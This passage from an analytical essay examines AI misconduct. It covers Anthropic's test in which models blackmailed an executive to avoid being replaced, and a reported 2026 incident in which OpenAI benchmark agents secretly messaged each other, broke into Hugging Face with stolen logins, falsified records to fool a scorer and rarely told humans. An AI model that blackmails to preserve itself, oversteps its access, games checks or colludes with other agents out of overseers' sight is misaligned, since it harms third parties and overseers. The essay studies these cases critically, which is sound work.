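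This makes it harder to separate misconduct caused by imitation from misconduct caused by reward. Reinforcement learning can cause misconduct directly, by rewarding it, or indirectly, by rewarding behaviour that belongs to an unpleasant character the model learned from human writing.

### Blackmail in an imaginary company

In June 2025, Anthropic published a test of 16 LLMs from several developers, each acting as an agent in charge of email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

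Without being told to, the models used information about a person to blackmail him, which is closer to ruthlessness than anything in the Lego or boat cases. The blackmail stopped when nobody planned to replace the model and its goal didn't conflict with the company's. Explicitly telling the models not to do such things reduced the blackmail but didn't eliminate it.

The scenario also has a very obvious plot. The affair and the planned replacement stood out more than they would among the hundreds of irrelevant messages in a real manager's inbox, and the model had few other ways to avoid being replaced. Fiction in a model's training data includes many stories in which a character in that position resorts to blackmail. Anthropic acknowledged that the set-up was artificial and said it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

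Claude Opus 4 sometimes wrote in its reasoning whether it thought the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. This could mean that models behave better when they suspect that someone is checking. It could also mean that the model has already settled into the role in the runs where it treats the story as real.

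### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code. It launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents later joined the attack.

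Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, with its filters against hacking turned off for the test.

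The trouble mostly began with tasks that had no solution. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they worked out how to produce the hidden codes without breaking in. But they had read about the benchmark and concluded that a grader would check their transcripts and disqualify them.

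OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the codes and received full marks. Instead, they spent days trying to fool a grader that didn't exist, and attacked Hugging Face partly to find out how the grader worked.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI system examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time and classify their stated reasons for joining. An agent could have several reasons.

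| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When limited to one main reason per agent, the classifier chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or earlier records for about 30%. Hostility to Hugging Face wasn't among the reasons listed. The company had computers that seemed useful, and the agents broke into them. This fits Byrnes's description of ruthlessness as indifference better than it fits malice.

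In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues sampled, agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task. One noted this, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Only a few were more careful. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen login details.

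An agent with access to someone else's email account asked the other agents whether it should write to a researcher to request a dataset. Another agent vetoed this, saying it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The veto is evidence against complete indifference to norms, but the same group was breaking into a company's servers at the time.

Agents almost never considered telling a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases where an agent considered it, and none of those agents did it. One wrote that reporting some exposed passwords wasn't its task.

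The agents treated each other much better. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts but give the others information. Many of the volunteers had concluded that they could no longer pass, so they were giving up little. Another agent cancelled an experiment because it put its own result at too much risk. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had sometimes included collaborating with other agents, which may explain much of this apparent generosity.

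The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain successful small tests of this. The aim was nearly always to fool the automatic scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide things from people. The agents showed little interest in hiding their reasoning, although a grader with the full transcript could have read that too. Wijk and colleagues suggest that training may be the cause, because OpenAI tries not to train on written reasoning and the agents may have learned that it doesn't affect their score. They add that the agents may also have got this idea from reading about the benchmark.

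These findings are less certain than they look from the numbers. There were more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, which was too much for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. Its analysis often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had given a malicious change to Hugging Face's software a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check closely how the agents' reasons had been classified, and an agent's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its behaviour.

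OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained the research model. Labs had been using large amounts of reinforcement learning for such agents since 2025, so OpenAI probably had too, but outsiders can't tell how much. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

In a presentation that Wijk and colleagues cite, OpenAI said that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May 2026, and that they continued to break into OpenAI's systems after the attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July. Agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards.

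### Are nearly all LLMs still decent?

The optimist in Byrnes's dialogue assumed that almost none of the LLMs people have encountered are ruthless sociopaths. Checking this requires counting separate examples, and repeated behaviour from the same model doesn't provide many. This applies both to the 700 attackers, which were copies of two models working on similar tasks, and to a million polite conversations with one chatbot.

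The public was using GPT-5.6 Sol in the same month that copies of it joined the attack. A user who found it considerate in ordinary conversations wasn't mistaken, but the investigators saw how it behaved under very different conditions, when it had an impossible task, powerful tools and other agents urging it on.

Ordinary use also seldom gives a model both a reason and an opportunity to wrong somebody. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 does, and the model wrongs somebody in half of those. A million conversations would include only five cases, and the people involved might not notice. The blackmail test put models in such a position every time, which is why the rates were so high.

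The premise holds if it means that LLM assistants treat their users decently in most conversations. Extending it to everything LLMs do was never safe, and since July 2026 there has been a large real-world case against doing so. The evidence does not show that these models are ruthless sociopaths in Byrnes's sense, because a few agents held back for reasons that look ethical, and nobody gave the others a clear choice between a person's life and a better score.

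The incident doesn't establish Byrnes's prediction about superintelligence either, because he mostly exempts today's LLMs from it. But it makes his expectation about reinforcement learning more plausible if the agents put their scores above other people's property because they had been rewarded for passing automatic checks.

### Imitation, reward or a badly designed test?

Such misconduct has three common explanations. The model may be copying bad characters from human writing, it may be pursuing whatever its training rewarded, or the testers may have set up a situation that made misconduct almost inevitable.

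Byrnes expects an LLM's faults to depend on how it was trained. He expects imitation to produce the whole range of human vices, such as spite and jealousy, and rewards from automatic checks to produce behaviour more like that of a genie that grants wishes literally. He thinks training on human approval produces flattery, and training on another LLM's approval produces attempts to trick that LLM. A model that has gone through several kinds of training may show a different fault in each situation. Byrnes says he isn't a heavy user of LLMs and relies on other people's reports, so this is more a hypothesis than a finding.

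Byrnes's example of imitation is Sydney, the Bing chatbot that in 2023 told a journalist to leave his wife. He says that Sydney's training involved no reinforcement learning, and that nobody would design an automatic check that rewards jealousy. One reader objected that other chatbots of the time had also learned from human writing but behaved this way far less. Imitation can explain where a model learned this behaviour, but not why Sydney showed it so often.

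The imitation account best fits Betley's experiment, where there was no reward to pursue and the malice disappeared when the request gave an innocent reason for the flawed code. It also explains much of the blackmail. It is less convincing for the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' messages somewhat resemble the way human hackers brag and help each other, but a model that was merely acting out a hacker story would have little reason to spend days on the details of a scoring program. Such dull work is more natural for a system that training has rewarded for passing checks.

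The reward account fits the Lego arm, the boat and the MACHIAVELLI agents almost completely, because they had learned nothing about human villains that would explain their behaviour. For the attack, it explains why the agents were mainly concerned with the scorer, and perhaps why they tried to alter records of their actions but not of their reasoning. It explains less easily why agents took risks for each other, unless training had also rewarded cooperation. Reward alone also doesn't explain Anthropic's result, in which the same cheating led to much less misconduct when the model had permission to cheat.

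The design of the test clearly contributed to the attack. OpenAI set impossible tasks, turned off the filters against hacking and connected supposedly isolated agents to a shared system. If every task had been solvable, there might have been no attack, so we can't use the incident to estimate how often agents would attack a company in ordinary use.

But a faulty test doesn't explain why the agents responded as they did. They could have reported that their tasks were impossible, which many of them had written in their reasoning. At least one agent under the same pressure refused to take part, so misconduct was avoidable.

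The attack most likely happened because training had rewarded the model for passing checks, and honest attempts at the impossible tasks couldn't pass. OpenAI could test this by running the same model on solvable and impossible tasks, with the same access to other systems, and comparing how often it went outside its instructions. It could also compare versions of the model from before and after reinforcement learning. METR's investigators couldn't run the research model because OpenAI had shut it down and blocked access to it after the incident.

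Removing impossible tasks from benchmarks would make the tests more accurate, but agents would still be given such tasks at work. A company may ask an agent to make its accounts balance when a receipt is missing, or to book a meeting for a day when nobody is free. An agent that invents a receipt or cancels somebody's appointment has done on a small scale what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face.
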